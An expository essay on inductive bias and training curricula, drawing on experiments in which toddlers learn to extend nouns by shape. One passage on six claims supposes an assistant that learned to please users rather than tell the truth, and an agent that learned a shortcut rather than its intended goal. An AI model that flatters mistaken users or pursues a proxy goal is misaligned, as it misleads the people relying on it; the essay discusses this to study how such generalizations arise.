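# Can Training Curricula Teach a Learner Which Features Should Carry Its Generalizations?

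## When several features fit the same examples

In machine learning, an inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another when both fit the training data. Any learner that handles new cases has such a bias, because more than one rule will fit its examples unless they cover every possible case. In neural networks, the bias mostly results from choices that developers made for other reasons, such as how to design the network and which of the available data to use. They often discover the bias only when the model receives an unfamiliar input. They could instead try to choose it by deciding which examples the network learns from and when. Toddlers may also learn a bias from examples. At around the age of two, they begin to extend the name of an object to others of the same shape, and some psychologists think they learn to do this from the nouns they already know.

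### Red circles and blue squares

Suppose a learner studies two invented words. Every "dax" in its training examples is a red circle, and every "wug" is a blue square. The learner then sees a blue circle. It will call the circle a dax if it goes by shape and a wug if it goes by colour.

A feature is a property of an example, such as shape or colour, that a learner can use to decide its answer. Here the two features agree on every training example, so a learner that attends only to colour gets a perfect training score, and so does one that attends only to shape. There are other possibilities too. Two colours and two shapes make four kinds of object, the learner has seen two of them, and there are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to name the remaining two:

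| Rule (anything else is a wug) | Blue circle | Red square |
|---|---|---|
| A dax is anything circular | dax | wug |
| A dax is anything red | wug | dax |
| A dax is both red and circular | wug | wug |
| A dax is red, or circular, or both | dax | dax |

All four rules fit the training data, and even a million more red circles would not eliminate any of them. One blue circle named "dax" would eliminate two, and a red square named "wug" would then leave only the shape rule. Without such examples, none of the four answers is a mistake in itself, because the blue circle has a right name only if someone has already decided what "dax" means. Designers usually have decided, but their examples do not show what they decided.

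The blue circle is a cue-conflict test, a test item on which two features that agreed in training point to different answers, so the learner's choice shows which one it uses. An ordinary test set of new red circles and blue squares could not show this. Researchers who study image networks often set shape against texture and report a score, also called shape bias, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either shape or texture. If a network gives 60 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 20 that match neither, its shape bias is 60/80, or 75 per cent. The calculation excludes the 20 answers that match neither, so a network can have a high shape bias and still misname many pictures.

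Colour and shape have equal predictivity in the dax example, meaning they indicate the right answer equally reliably. A particular network may still rely more on one of them because it extracts that one more easily.

### From one word to words in general

A designer can resolve the ambiguity in "dax" by adding blue circles and red squares, but only for that pair of words. If the next new word comes with a single green triangle, the learner faces the same ambiguity again. A preference that carries over from old words to new ones would help.

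*Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes first-order from second-order generalization. A child who hears "ball" for several balls and "cup" for several cups learns that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. In first-order generalization, the child extends a learned category to new members, and can recognise a ball they have never seen. The child may also notice that things with the same name tend to have the same shape. This is second-order generalization, in which the child learns what kind of feature organizes categories in general and applies it to new categories. The child can then hear a new word once, for one object, and have a good guess about what else the word covers.

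A learner can take the first step without the second. It may know the shapes of fifty kinds of thing and still have no expectation about the fifty-first. To test for this expectation, an experimenter needs a word and an object that are both new to the learner.

### The dax experiment

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones ran such a test with two- and three-year-olds in *The Importance of Shape in Early Lexical Learning* (1988). In the session described in Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog*, a blue, wooden, U-shaped toy about two inches across sat on a table, and the experimenter said, "This is a dax." Some of the test toys had the same shape as the dax but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge instead of wood, and some matched it in size and texture but had another shape. The experimenter either picked up one toy and asked whether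 it was a dax, or held up two and asked which of them was.

The paired question is a cue-conflict test. A child choosing between a large U and a small object of another shape must go by either shape or size. The children went by shape, giving the name to toys shaped like the original and not to others, and the adults whom Landau, Smith and Jones tested did the same. A difference in size hardly deterred them. Smith and Pereira (2009), in *Shape, Action, Symbolic Play, and Words*, recall that the children accepted objects 100 times the size of the original. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012), in *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*, give the sizes in the experiment as 1 : 1.25 : 4, a much narrower range that still includes a dax four times as large as the first.

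This tendency to extend a name by shape is the original sense of "shape bias". It seems to depend partly on hearing a name. When experimenters asked three- and four-year-olds for another object that "goes with" the first, without using a new word, the children showed no such preference for shape.

The early experiments were weak by present standards. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith from the original team, concede in their review, *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, that the samples were too small and the statistical tests underpowered, and that the wording of the question and the choice of objects both affect the outcome. They still judge the effect robust after thirty years of further work, much of it by other laboratories, though more selective than the phrase "shape bias" suggests. An English-speaking child who hears "a dax" extends the word by shape, but one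 who hears "some dax" for a non-solid substance attends to the material. If children have a second-order rule, it includes some knowledge of when not to rely on shape.

Later researchers mostly use a three-way choice. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* (Yee, Jones and Smith, 2012) describes a version in which one test object matches the named one only in shape, another only in colour and the third only in texture, so a child who guesses will pick the shape match a third of the time. Because the shapes are simple and the matches exact, a child needs little skill at analysing shapes to succeed and only has to know that shape is probably the relevant feature. The difference between being able to detect a feature and relying on it will also matter for networks.

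Nothing about the dax itself forces a learner to generalize by shape. Van der Zee and colleagues gave a modified version of the task to Gable, a five-year-old Border Collie who could reliably fetch 43 toys by name. After ten minutes of practice with a furry, light-blue dax, Gable chose between pairs of objects. When one was the size of the dax and the other was larger, Gable brought back the one of the right size in all ten trials. When only one had the right shape, Gable chose it in one of eight trials. A second invented object, the "gnark", gave a weaker result in the same direction, with 13 size matches in 18 trials. After living with the dax for 39 days, Gable chose by texture instead. One dog is weak evidence about dogs in general, and Gable had far more practice with the word than the children did. Still, Gable and the children drew different rules from much the same lesson, and Gable's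 rule changed with longer exposure. A possible reason for the difference, according to Scientific American, is that dogs explore objects with their mouths, which makes size and texture easier to notice than outline.

### Two meanings of curriculum

A training curriculum is a deliberate choice of the mix of examples a network learns from, their order, or both. The mix is which examples are in the training data and in what proportions. The order is when the network sees each example, with the mix held fixed.

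A curriculum designer might have 900 ambiguous examples, all red circles and blue squares, and 100 informative ones, blue circles with the name "dax" and red squares with the name "wug". The designer has to choose the mix, which includes whether to use the 100 informative examples at all, and the order, which includes whether to show them at the start, at the end or scattered throughout.

People easily confuse the effect of the order of training examples with the effect of their mix. Suppose one network studies the 100 informative examples first and then the 900 ambiguous ones, and ends up naming by shape, while a second studies only the 900 and ends up naming by colour. This comparison can't show that the order mattered, because the second network never saw the 100 informative examples, which might have had the same effect at any point in training. To test the order, an experimenter needs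 a third network that studies the same 1,000 examples in shuffled order. If it does just as well as the first, order made no difference with those examples, but the mix may still explain the whole difference between the first two networks.

Some learners cannot be affected by the order of their training examples. For instance, a learner might score how well each rule predicts each example, multiply each rule's scores together, and pick the rule with the highest product. The product is the same in any order, so the learner always picks the same rule. A neural network instead adjusts its weights a little after each batch of examples, starting from where the previous adjustment left them. Two networks that see identical data in different orders can therefore end up with different weights. Researchers use the term path dependence for the degree to which a trained model depends on the route training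 took as well as on the final data and objective. The size of this effect in practice has to be measured by experiment.

The research on children mostly concerns the mix of training examples rather than their order. When Smith and colleagues taught names to 17-month-olds, they varied which categories the children encountered and whether the categories had names, but did not compare different orders of lessons.

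### The argument in six claims

The case for teaching networks as toddlers seem to teach themselves runs through six claims:

1. Children learn the shape bias from the names they hear.
2. Networks can learn the same kind of second-order rule.
3. A taught preference can beat the network's default one.
4. Order adds something to the mix, and the preference survives later training.
5. Relying on the intended feature produces the intended behaviour.
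6. What holds for visual features holds for goals and values.

Psychologists disagree about claim 1. Smith and colleagues hold that learning object names trains a child's attention, which then makes further names easier to learn. *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* presents the rival account that children have a general belief that shape is a good sign of an object's kind, and that a new name merely prompts them to use it. In that study, three-year-olds favoured shape both when asked to extend a name and when asked for an object of the same kind. Van der Zee and colleagues look to the evolution of the human visual system for an explanation. Toddlers are a model for a training curriculum only to the extent that learning names is what trains their attention to shape.

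Claim 2 requires the network to take a regularity shared by the categories it has learned and apply it to a new category, not just to perform well on new balls and cups. Yee and colleagues cite several computer models of word learning, some of them neural networks, in which a shape bias emerges this way. However, a model built to imitate a toddler may start with no strong preference for any feature, and claim 3 concerns networks that already have one. In those networks, the taught preference has to hold on examples where the easier feature would work just as well.

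Claim 4 is about both order and durability. Durability matters because developers commonly train a model in stages. Pretraining is a long first stage on broad data, and fine-tuning is a shorter stage that follows on chosen data. A network might learn to name objects by shape and then go through another stage in which every dax is again a red circle. If it drifted back to naming by colour, it would make no errors in that stage, so nothing in the training would correct it.

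Designers usually want a model to rely on shape because they hope it will then keep working when the background changes or the picture is poor. They also hope to steer it away from shortcuts, which are features that work in training but fail in other conditions where the designer wants the model to work. Claim 5 is that relying on shape does make a model more robust in this way. A cue-conflict test cannot establish this, since it measures only which feature the network used.

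Claim 6 extends the argument to agents and assistants, the cases furthest from the toddler. An agent that always found its reward at a red door on the left may have learned to seek red doors or to go left. An assistant whose training examples were all both truthful and agreeable may have learned to tell the truth or to please. A user who is mistaken and would rather not hear it would separate the two, as the blue circle does. The ambiguity has the same form as the toddler's, but people can't read truthfulness off an example the way they can read its colour, and an agent's goal governs a long series of actions, while a name is a single answer.

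The argument depends on some of these claims more than others. If claim 1 were false, the toddler would no longer be a precedent, but engineers might still be able to teach networks a preference in some other way. A curriculum could also work through its mix of examples alone, even if their order didn't help. But if further training follows, the rest of claim 4 must be true for the curriculum to work. And unless claim 6 is also true, a designer could learn little about an assistant's honesty from success with shapes and colours.

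## How early nouns teach toddlers to attend to shape

Early nouns could teach a child to attend to shape only if things with the same name usually have the same shape, and if the child learns a fair number of these nouns before the preference for shape appears. Samuelson and Smith (1999), in *Early noun vocabularies*, looked for both patterns in children learning English.

### What early nouns have in common

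Samuelson and Smith took 312 nouns from the MacArthur Communicative Development Inventory, a checklist of words that children commonly use between 16 and 30 months, on which parents mark the ones their child says. Thirteen university students judged whether each noun names solid things and whether those things are alike in shape, colour or material. A judgement counted only if at least 11 of the 13 students agreed on it.

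By this standard, 197 of the nouns (63 per cent) name solid things and only 14 name non-solid ones. The students judged 150 nouns (48 per cent) to name things alike in shape, 51 in material and 11 in colour. Some nouns counted twice, such as "crayon", which counted for both shape and material. Another 122, including "animal" and "food", did not meet the standard for any of the three properties. Shape is by far the most common similarity, but a child who assumed that every noun on the list named things alike in shape would be right only about half the time. The gap between shape and material narrowed when Samuelson and Smith required only eight students to agree, with 209 nouns counting as alike in shape and 164 as alike in material.

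An imperfect link between nouns and shape may be enough to teach a shape bias. Samuelson and Smith cite a simulation in which a neural network acquired the bias even though only half of its count nouns (nouns like "cup" that have a plural) named things well matched in shape.

It is harder to tell whether the preference for shape or the shape-based vocabulary came first. Children might favour shape from the start and learn the names that fit, in which case their vocabulary would result from the preference and could not explain it. However, the nouns children hear follow the same pattern. Sandhofer and Smith, as reported by Samuelson and Smith, looked at 43 of the nouns mothers used most often while playing with young children, and 58 per cent named things alike in shape. Children also didn't learn the shape-based names first, as they might have if they had favoured shape from the start. Names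 for solid things alike in shape made up about 40 per cent of a child's nouns whether the child knew few nouns or many.

### When the preference appears

Samuelson and Smith then tested 58 children between 17 and 33 months old, whose parents had marked which nouns their child said. In the test with solid objects, a child handled a wooden disc with a wedge cut out of it, an object with the same shape in another material such as Styrofoam, and a piece of wood with a different shape. The experimenter held up the disc, called it by an invented name such as "my lom", and asked the child to show "your lom". A child who guessed would pick the object with the same shape half the time.

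Samuelson (2000) reports in *Attentional Biases in Artificial Noun Learning Tasks* that only the children who already had about 150 nouns chose the shape match reliably more often than chance. When the named object was pink hair gel formed into a U, no group reliably chose the material match, not even the 23 children with more than 250 nouns. This is consistent with what they had had the chance to learn, because the checklist contains very few names for non-solid substances.

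Children who know more nouns are also older, so something else about growing up might produce the preference for shape. Children with fewer than 50 nouns averaged 20 months of age, and those with more than 250 averaged 29 months. Samuelson and Smith found that the number of nouns predicted a child's shape choices for solid objects (p < .04), while age alone fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). But the published test statistics imply that the number of nouns accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation among children and age for 6 or 7 per cent, so it is hard to separate their effects in this sample.

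Later studies strengthen the evidence for a link with vocabulary. Kucker and colleagues conclude from several studies that vocabulary predicts the shape bias better than age does, and that children who are late to talk do not show the usual bias. *Vocabulary and automatic attention* (Bakopoulou, Lorenz and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of British children aged 17 to 31 months. Among the 55 children in the main analysis, those who said more nouns chose the shape match more often. The correlation was 0.32, so vocabulary accounted for about a tenth of the variation.

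Bakopoulou and colleagues also filmed the children's eyes. Before the experimenter said the name, the children looked equally at the two test objects. Afterwards, children with larger vocabularies looked more quickly to the object they would choose, usually the shape match, while those with smaller vocabularies looked back and forth more. This is roughly what we would expect if learning nouns trains a child's attention to respond to a name.

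In *Shape and the first hundred nouns*, Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith (2004) followed eight children from about 17 months old, when they said fewer than 25 nouns, and repeated the naming test every three weeks. Parents kept diaries of their children's new words, according to *Beyond modeling abstractions*. As the children learned nouns, they paid more attention to shape in the test, and at about the same time they began to learn new nouns faster. Following the same children avoids comparing children who may differ in other ways, although each child was also getting older as their vocabulary grew.

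*They call it like they see it* (Samuelson and Smith, 2005) reports that the bias emerged in this study once children had more than 50 nouns. The difference between 50 and 150 may come from the methods. The higher figure is roughly the upper boundary of a group in the 1999 study with 51 to 155 nouns. That group had only ten children, who each made four choices with solid objects, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. The eight children in the later study also had repeated practice at the task.

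Samuelson and Smith suggested in 2005 that an easier task could explain why some researchers find systematic naming as early as 11 to 14 months. Those researchers showed infants several examples of a familiar kind of object and let them practise with the name, while a child in the usual test hears one new name for one strange object. If such help can lower the age at which children succeed, neither 50 nor 150 is likely to be a fixed threshold.

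The 2005 study also produced some evidence against the learning account. Samuelson and Smith recorded what toddlers called unfamiliar objects that nobody had named for them. One child, for example, called an irregular lump of purple clay a "dinosaur". The children's names tended to follow shape, and in a group aged 17 to 24 months this seemed true even of those who were only starting to talk. Some attention to shape may therefore come before the nouns that supposedly teach it. Correlations can't settle this, and the stronger evidence for learning comes from experiments in which researchers changed which nouns children knew.

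### From single names to faster learning

Smith and colleagues designed their experiments around a four-step account. A child first learns names for particular objects, then makes first-order generalizations about each category, and then makes the second-order generalization about names in general. Finally, the child uses this rule to learn more names from fewer examples, and each new name adds to the evidence for the rule.

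The account has a gap at its second step. A kitchen chair and an overstuffed armchair have quite different outlines, and a child who can't see what their shapes have in common has no common shape to generalize from. Smith and colleagues left open whether learning names builds on an existing ability to represent shape or helps to create it. Ten years later, Yee and colleagues tested 55 children between 18 and 24 months old on "shape caricatures", grey Styrofoam models that reduced a truck or an ice cream to two to four simple blocks. They also followed ten more for six months. Children learned to recognize the caricatures before they showed a shape bias with new names. A child seems to need some skill at seeing abstract shape before they can learn from the regularity among nouns.

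### Teaching four invented names

For their first experiment, Smith and colleagues recruited sixteen 17-month-olds. Children that age do not yet systematically extend names to new objects by shape. Eight of them came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks to learn the invented names "wif", "zup", "dax" and "lug". Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The other eight had no training and took only the tests.

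The experimenter, a parent and the child played with each pair for five minutes, and the experimenter named each object at least ten times. Halfway through, the experimenter brought out a contrast object, which had the colour of one member of the pair and the texture of the other but a different shape. The experimenter would say, "Oh, that's not a dax," and put it away.

These lessons were much less ambiguous than a set of red circles and blue squares would be, because they included informative examples from the start. The two daxes had different colours and textures, so neither property could be what made them daxes. The contrast object then showed the child that having a dax's colour or texture was not enough to make something a dax.

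In week 8 the experimenter held up a training object, named it and asked the child to get another. The child faced the usual choice among three new objects, so guessing would match shape about 33 per cent of the time. The trained children chose by shape 88 per cent of the time and the untrained children 36 per cent.

That result shows only first-order generalization. The test for a second-order rule came in week 9, with new objects and new names such as "veet" and "gazzer". The trained children chose the shape match in 70 per cent of trials, against 34 per cent for the untrained children, so learning four categories had changed how they extended the name of a new one.

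The training also seemed to affect what the children learned at home. On the parents' checklists, the trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names over eight weeks, and the untrained children gained 13.8. The two groups did not differ in how many other words they learned, which suggests that the training taught something specific to naming objects rather than making the children more talkative.

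The extra words had another possible explanation. Unlike the untrained children's parents, the trained children's parents had watched an experimenter repeatedly name objects for seven weeks, and they might have started doing the same at home.

### Removing the shared shape or the names

Smith and colleagues ran a second experiment partly to deal with this problem. They assigned 24 more 17-month-olds to three groups of eight, which each came for six weekly play sessions. One group received the original training. Another learned four names for the same eight objects, but the objects were paired differently, so that two names went with a colour and two with a texture. The last group played with the original same-shape pairs but heard no names, and the experimenter instead said things like "here is one, here is another".

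| Training | What each pair shared | Trained categories: choices by the shared property | New objects and names: choices by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape pairs with names | Shape | 66% | 65% |
| Mixed pairs with names | Colour or texture | 67% | 34% |
| Shape pairs without names | Shape | 62% | 32% |

All three groups learned something about the categories they played with, but only the group that had both names and a shared shape favoured shape when given new names. The other two groups chose at about chance level.

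The children with mixed pairs had as many visits, as much practice with the experimenter and as many names as the first group. Their parents also saw plenty of naming they could have copied at home. Yet the children did not develop a shape bias, and they gained fewer object names than the first group. Their four categories had no property in common, so they learned that one name went with a colour and another with a texture, but did not learn a rule about names in general.

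The group without names is the more informative comparison. These children had handled the same shape pairs as the first group and had clearly noticed the shapes. When tested on the trained categories with names they had never heard, they extended the names by shape 62 per cent of the time, so they understood the task and could apply a new word to a familiar category. With unfamiliar objects, their shape choices fell to 32 per cent. They had learned that shape mattered for these four kinds of toy, but apparently not that it mattered for names.

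Naming seems to have done more than make the sessions livelier and get children to look harder at the toys. Smith and colleagues had two scorers, who did not know the hypotheses, count how often the experimenter drew attention to each object and how often the child looked at it. These counts did not differ reliably among the groups. The experiment can't show whether only a word would have this effect, since the researchers did not test another signal, such as a distinctive sound for each pair.

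The evidence that the shape bias itself speeds up word learning is weaker than the evidence that training produces the bias. By the fifth weekly session, the children with named shape pairs already knew more object names than those with mixed pairs, and by the seventh they were ahead of the group without names. But the researchers did not test for the second-order rule until week 8, so they could not tell whether it appeared before the extra words, and the training might have caused both.

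Two other results suggest that the shape bias comes before faster noun learning. According to Yee and colleagues, Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith followed eight children and found that the bias grew stronger just before noun learning sped up. Samuelson taught toddlers aged 15 to 21 months twelve real nouns for solid things, such as "bucket" and "ladder", and compared them with toddlers who learned names for substances. The children who learned nouns for solid things had a shape bias by the ninth week, but the others did not develop a bias towards material. The two groups' vocabularies grew at similar rates during the lessons, and the children with the shape bias pulled ahead only in the month afterwards.

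### Eight children to a group

These experiments are very small. Smith and colleagues had eight children in each group, and each child made eight choices in a test. If one child in a group went from guessing to always choosing by shape, the group's average would rise by about eight percentage points. For comparison, Lorenz and Kucker tested 336 children in *To Touch or Not to Touch*, a study of how vocabulary and handling objects affect attention to shape.

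The main effect is too large to come from one or two unusual children, and it appeared in both experiments, at 70 and 65 per cent. Its exact size is much less certain, and so is the comparison between the two control groups. Each control group had eight children, so a weak preference in either could have looked like guessing. Another limitation is that the vocabulary figures come from parents, who knew what training their child had received.

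Samuelson is an author of Smith and colleagues' experiments, the study with real nouns, and the next training study, on varied examples, so the training results also don't come from several independent teams.

The lessons were also simpler than ordinary life. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, their categories depended perfectly and exclusively on shape, which may have made the rule unusually easy to find. The two objects in a pair had exactly the same shape, whereas real chairs and trucks vary. The vocabulary studies make it plausible that the much messier set of nouns in a toddler's home teaches the rule in the same way, but these experiments show only that a few very clear examples can teach it.

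### Varied and similar examples

In *Learn locally, think globally* (2010), Perry, Samuelson and colleagues varied how much the objects in a category differed from one another, which Smith and colleagues had not done. They taught twelve categories to sixteen 18-month-olds, again with eight children in each group. One group learned from sets of very similar objects and the other from sets of varied ones.

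Both groups learned the names of the objects they trained with, but only the children who had seen varied examples extended those names to new objects of the same kind. They also began learning words faster outside the laboratory. A child who has seen only near-identical buckets has little evidence about which of their many shared properties makes something a bucket, and seeing varied buckets rules out most of those properties. Samuelson's own explanation, in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2010), is that similar examples help children learn specific names for specific objects, while varied ones teach them more about the whole category.

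The two groups unexpectedly differed in how they applied new names. Children from the varied group went by shape when an object was solid and by material when it was not. The others still went by shape even when the object was made of hair gel or shaving cream, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Exposure to More Diverse Objects Speeds Word Learning in Tots*. Variety had apparently taught children when not to rely on shape.

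This result is surprising for eight 18-month-olds, because even the children with more than 250 nouns in Samuelson and Smith's sample, who were nearly a year older on average, did not reliably use material for non-solid things. Perry and colleagues could not say exactly why variety had helped so much. If the finding holds up in larger groups, what a child learns from a set of categories would depend on the range of examples within each one, as well as on the number of categories and the property they share.

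## What toddlers could not be taught, and what they may have learned instead

If naming things that share a shape can teach toddlers to attend to shape, naming things that share some other property might teach them to attend to that property instead. But Samuelson's lessons about substances did not give toddlers a preference for material. Psychologists in Britain later adapted Smith and colleagues' lessons twice, first to teach infants to attend to what objects do, and then to teach late-talking children to attend to shape.

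### Names for substances

Ten of the 20 toddlers in Samuelson's experiment learned twelve names for substances, such as "glitter", "lotion" and "Jell-O". Each name went with three examples of the same material in different amounts, colours and shapes. The Jell-O, for instance, was red, orange or blue, and came as one large pile, a few small piles or a teddy bear, which lost its shape as the child ate it. The other ten toddlers learned names for solid things from equally varied examples, including a wide red wooden ladder, a taller white plastic one and a short pink metal one.

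By the ninth week, the toddlers who had learned names like "ladder" chose by shape more often than the others, with hair gel and face cream as well as with wood. English names for substances like gel and cream do not depend on shape, so these toddlers had applied the shape rule too broadly.

The toddlers taught about solid things may have ended up with larger vocabularies than those taught about substances only because the unusual lessons about substances had held the second group back. To check, Samuelson brought ten more toddlers to the laboratory for nine weeks and gave them the same tests but taught them no nouns. Their vocabularies did not differ significantly from those of the toddlers taught about substances, so the lessons about solid things probably helped.

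Samuelson suggests that no preference for material appeared because children may have to learn names for substances one at a time, as exceptions, until they know enough of them to notice what the names have in common. Toddlers this young know very few such names, and twelve more may not be enough to reveal the pattern. Lotion may also be hard to recognise as the same stuff when it never keeps its shape. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

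### Names for what things do

Adults often name an object by its function, even when it looks like something else. For example, they call slippers shaped like rabbits "slippers". Young children mostly go by shape instead, and Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond the Shape of Things*, asked whether function is too difficult an idea for them.

The experimenter taught twelve 17-month-olds four invented names in weekly twelve-minute sessions. A "kiv" could cut Play-Doh, a "dax" picked up flowers with a magnet, a "pisk" made a noise when shaken, and a "zav" pressed a pattern into Play-Doh. The two objects with each name did the same thing but differed in shape and colour. As in Smith and colleagues' lessons, the experimenter brought out a contrast object. It had the shape of one kiv and the colour of the other but failed to cut, and the experimenter said this was why it was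 not a kiv. Another twelve infants played with the same objects for as long, without hearing the names or seeing what the objects could do.

Two weeks after the last lesson, the infants heard new names for new objects with new functions, such as soaking up water. They chose among three objects, one matching the named object in function, one in shape and one in colour. The trained infants chose by function 58 per cent of the time. The others did so 40 per cent of the time, which was not reliably different from the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The trained infants had therefore made a second-order generalization about a feature that children do not usually favour until they are several years older.

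This experiment has a weaker control than Smith and colleagues'. The untrained infants got neither the names nor the demonstrations, so the names may not have been necessary. During the test, the experimenter also said what the named object was for and showed whether each of the three choices could do the same. The trained infants had watched such demonstrations for seven weeks, so they may have learned to match objects by what they do in this sort of game without learning anything general about names.

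The new preference did not speed up word learning at home, where the two groups' vocabularies grew at similar rates. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues point out that the untrained infants already tended to go by shape, which may have helped them just as much. Familiar objects such as spoons have both a typical shape and a typical function, so a child could usually get the name right from either.

If function isn't too difficult for infants, they must start with shape for some other reason. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues think they do so because shape is easier to perceive. A child can see a spoon's shape whenever the spoon is in view, but has to use it, or watch someone else use it, to find out what it does. Shape therefore has greater availability, meaning that it is easier for this learner to extract and use. Availability also affects which features networks prefer.

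### Late talkers

Late talkers are children who know unusually few words for their age and have no known condition that explains the delay. Most studies find that they lack the usual shape bias. In *Late Talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities* (2024), Zuniga-Montanez and Krott tried to teach them this bias with lessons closely modelled on those of Smith and colleagues.

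Fourteen children aged two and three took part, all below the 25th percentile for vocabulary. Seven learned four invented names, each for a pair of objects with the same shape. The other seven learned 28 real words, such as "giraffe" and "cheese", from an experimenter who did not draw attention to shape. This control was partly an ethical choice, because the health service that helped find the children required that everyone receive useful lessons.

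The children with shape lessons extended learned names by shape 57 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the other children. With new names and objects, the figures fell to 39 and 35 per cent, both close to chance. The late talkers given shape lessons had made the first-order generalization but apparently not the second-order one. Their vocabularies also grew no faster than those of the children who had learned real words.

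Zuniga-Montanez and Krott argue that the experiment was large enough to detect a general shape bias, because it detected the effect on trained names and was almost as large as Smith and colleagues' experiments. This is only partly convincing, since the effect on new names could be real but smaller. The published average and spread give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 27 to 52 per cent for the trained children's shape choices with new names. That rules out an effect as large as the 65 to 70 per cent that Smith and colleagues found in 17-month-olds, but not a moderate one.

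### When lessons spread to new names

The experiments so far gave these results:

| Lessons | Children taught | Trained names | New names | Vocabulary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve nouns for solid things (Samuelson) | 10 | Not reported | Shape bias | Faster after the lessons |
| Twelve nouns for substances (Samuelson) | 10 | Not reported | No material bias | No faster than without lessons |
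| Four names based on function (Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues) | 12 | 57% by function | 58% by function | No faster than in control group |
| Four names based on shape, for late talkers (Zuniga-Montanez and Krott) | 7 | 57% by shape | 39% by shape | No faster than with real words |

Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues conclude from the first three rows that a few lessons can teach infants a preference only if their wider experience strongly supports it. Shape and function help identify many objects in an infant's home, but material seldom does, because infants encounter few things that people name by material.

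The results fit this proposal but don't test it properly, because the lessons differed in more than the feature they taught. Infants in the function lessons saw a contrast object and heard why the name did not apply to it, while Samuelson's toddlers learned from positive examples alone. A better test would use contrast objects and explanations to teach names based on material, or teach the same material names to children whose language has more names of this kind.

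The late talkers also show that support in the surrounding language isn't enough. They heard English at home, where many of the common nouns name things alike in shape, and the lessons taught the same pattern. Zuniga-Montanez and Krott suspect that late talkers have trouble with statistical learning, the ability to pick up regularities from repeated examples. A child who struggles to see what two daxes have in common will not learn much about categories in general from four such categories. The support may therefore have to come from what a child has already learned. Zuniga-Montanez and Krott suggest that late talkers might need more categories or more repetition, but nobody knows whether seven weeks was too short.

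### Attention to shape or belief in kinds

Even when training works, psychologists disagree about what the child has learned. In Smith and Samuelson's attentional learning account, the shape bias is a habit of attention. A child repeatedly hears phrases like "this is a cup" while looking at solid things whose names depend on their shape. Eventually, hearing such a phrase is enough to draw the child's attention to shape, even if the child has no idea why shape matters.

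Their opponents think children assume that a noun names a kind, a category whose members have more in common than their looks. Cats, for example, share behaviour and internal anatomy as well as shape. If children use shape only as evidence of an object's kind, they should disregard it when they have better evidence.

Smith and colleagues' training experiment is the best evidence for the attentional account, because toddlers who played with the same-shape pairs without hearing names did not develop a general preference for shape. However, someone who favors an explanation based on kinds could say that the other toddlers inferred from the names that each pair was a kind, and so had a reason to learn from what the pair had in common.

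The two accounts differ more clearly on what should happen when nobody names the object. If the preference is a habit that names trigger, it should be weak or absent without a name. The three-year-olds in *How Specific is the Shape Bias?*, by Diesendruck and Bloom (2003), favoured shape even when the object wasn't named. Children also favoured shape when deciding which other objects shared a property relevant to an object's category. But three-year-olds have already learned many nouns, so these results do not show where their knowledge about shape came from.

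Samuelson and Smith found something similar in younger children in 2005. They tested 80 toddlers aged 17 to 24 months, naming the object for some and asking others only for another one like it. Children who heard a name and knew more than 50 nouns chose the shape match over 70 per cent of the time. Among those who heard no name, children who knew more than 75 nouns still chose it 60 per cent of the time, well above the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Samuelson and Smith accepted that the bias was broader and less dependent on an explicit name than they had thought. They also noted that a network that learns by association can generalize this way, so the result did not refute their account.

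In *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (2005), Cimpian and Markman made the more radical objection that children in many of the earlier experiments had chosen by shape only because the experimenter had made them choose something. In their own experiments, a frog puppet named photographs of familiar objects in "frog language", and children aged three to five had to find another object with the same name. For a hat, the choices might be a shirt and a chocolate with an outline similar to the hat's. Preschoolers often don't recognise a broad category such as clothing, so neither choice may have seemed right to them.

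When the children had to pick one of the two pictures, they chose the shape match 74 per cent of the time. Another group could also put their sticker on a blank sheet to say that the object was not there. They chose the shape match 27 per cent of the time and the blank sheet 59 per cent. Cimpian and Markman then replaced the shirt with a hat of a different shape. Children who had to pick a picture chose the other hat 72 per cent of the time. With the blank sheet available, children chose the object of the same kind 49 per cent of the time and the shape match 19 per cent.

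These experiments are strong evidence that preschoolers do not think "hat" means "anything with this outline", but weaker evidence about the dax task. A child who already knows what a hat is can use that knowledge to reject a chocolate, but knows little about a new object like a dax except how it looks and feels. Cimpian and Markman accept that shape is useful when children have to work out for themselves what else a new word covers.

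Booth, Waxman and Huang disputed the attentional account in the same year, but accepted that the shape bias exists and argued that it comes from conceptual knowledge. In related experiments, Booth and Waxman found that what they told children about an object changed how the children used its visible features. When they described it as a living thing, children extended its name by shape and texture together. When they described it as an artefact, something people had made, children followed the usual pattern for artefacts, even if the object had eyes. Supporters of the attentional account answer that the words of a description are also cues, and that children can learn by association to attend to texture when they hear words about living things.

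In *An attentional learning account of the shape bias*, Smith and Samuelson (2006) replied to both 2005 articles, clarifying what their account claims and how they interpret the disputed results. The two articles contradicted each other, since Cimpian and Markman thought the shape bias was an artefact of the experiments and Booth, Waxman and Huang thought it was real.

Some of the researchers have since moved closer to agreement. Gelman and Waxman (2009), who favour the conceptual view, wrote in a reply that young children rely on both their simple theories and the statistics they observe. Smith, Colunga and Yoshida complain in *Knowledge as Process* that the literature on early word learning is unproductively contentious. No experiment described here rules out a mixture, in which children expect nouns to name kinds and learn from examples which features are good evidence of a kind.

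### Children with different experience

Learning many names doesn't guarantee a shape bias. Tek and colleagues reported in 2008 that young autistic children did not show the bias even when they had learned a sizeable vocabulary. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues cite that study when they list autistic children, along with late talkers, among those who do not develop the bias naturally. These children evidently learn names in some other way, or attend to other things when they learn them.

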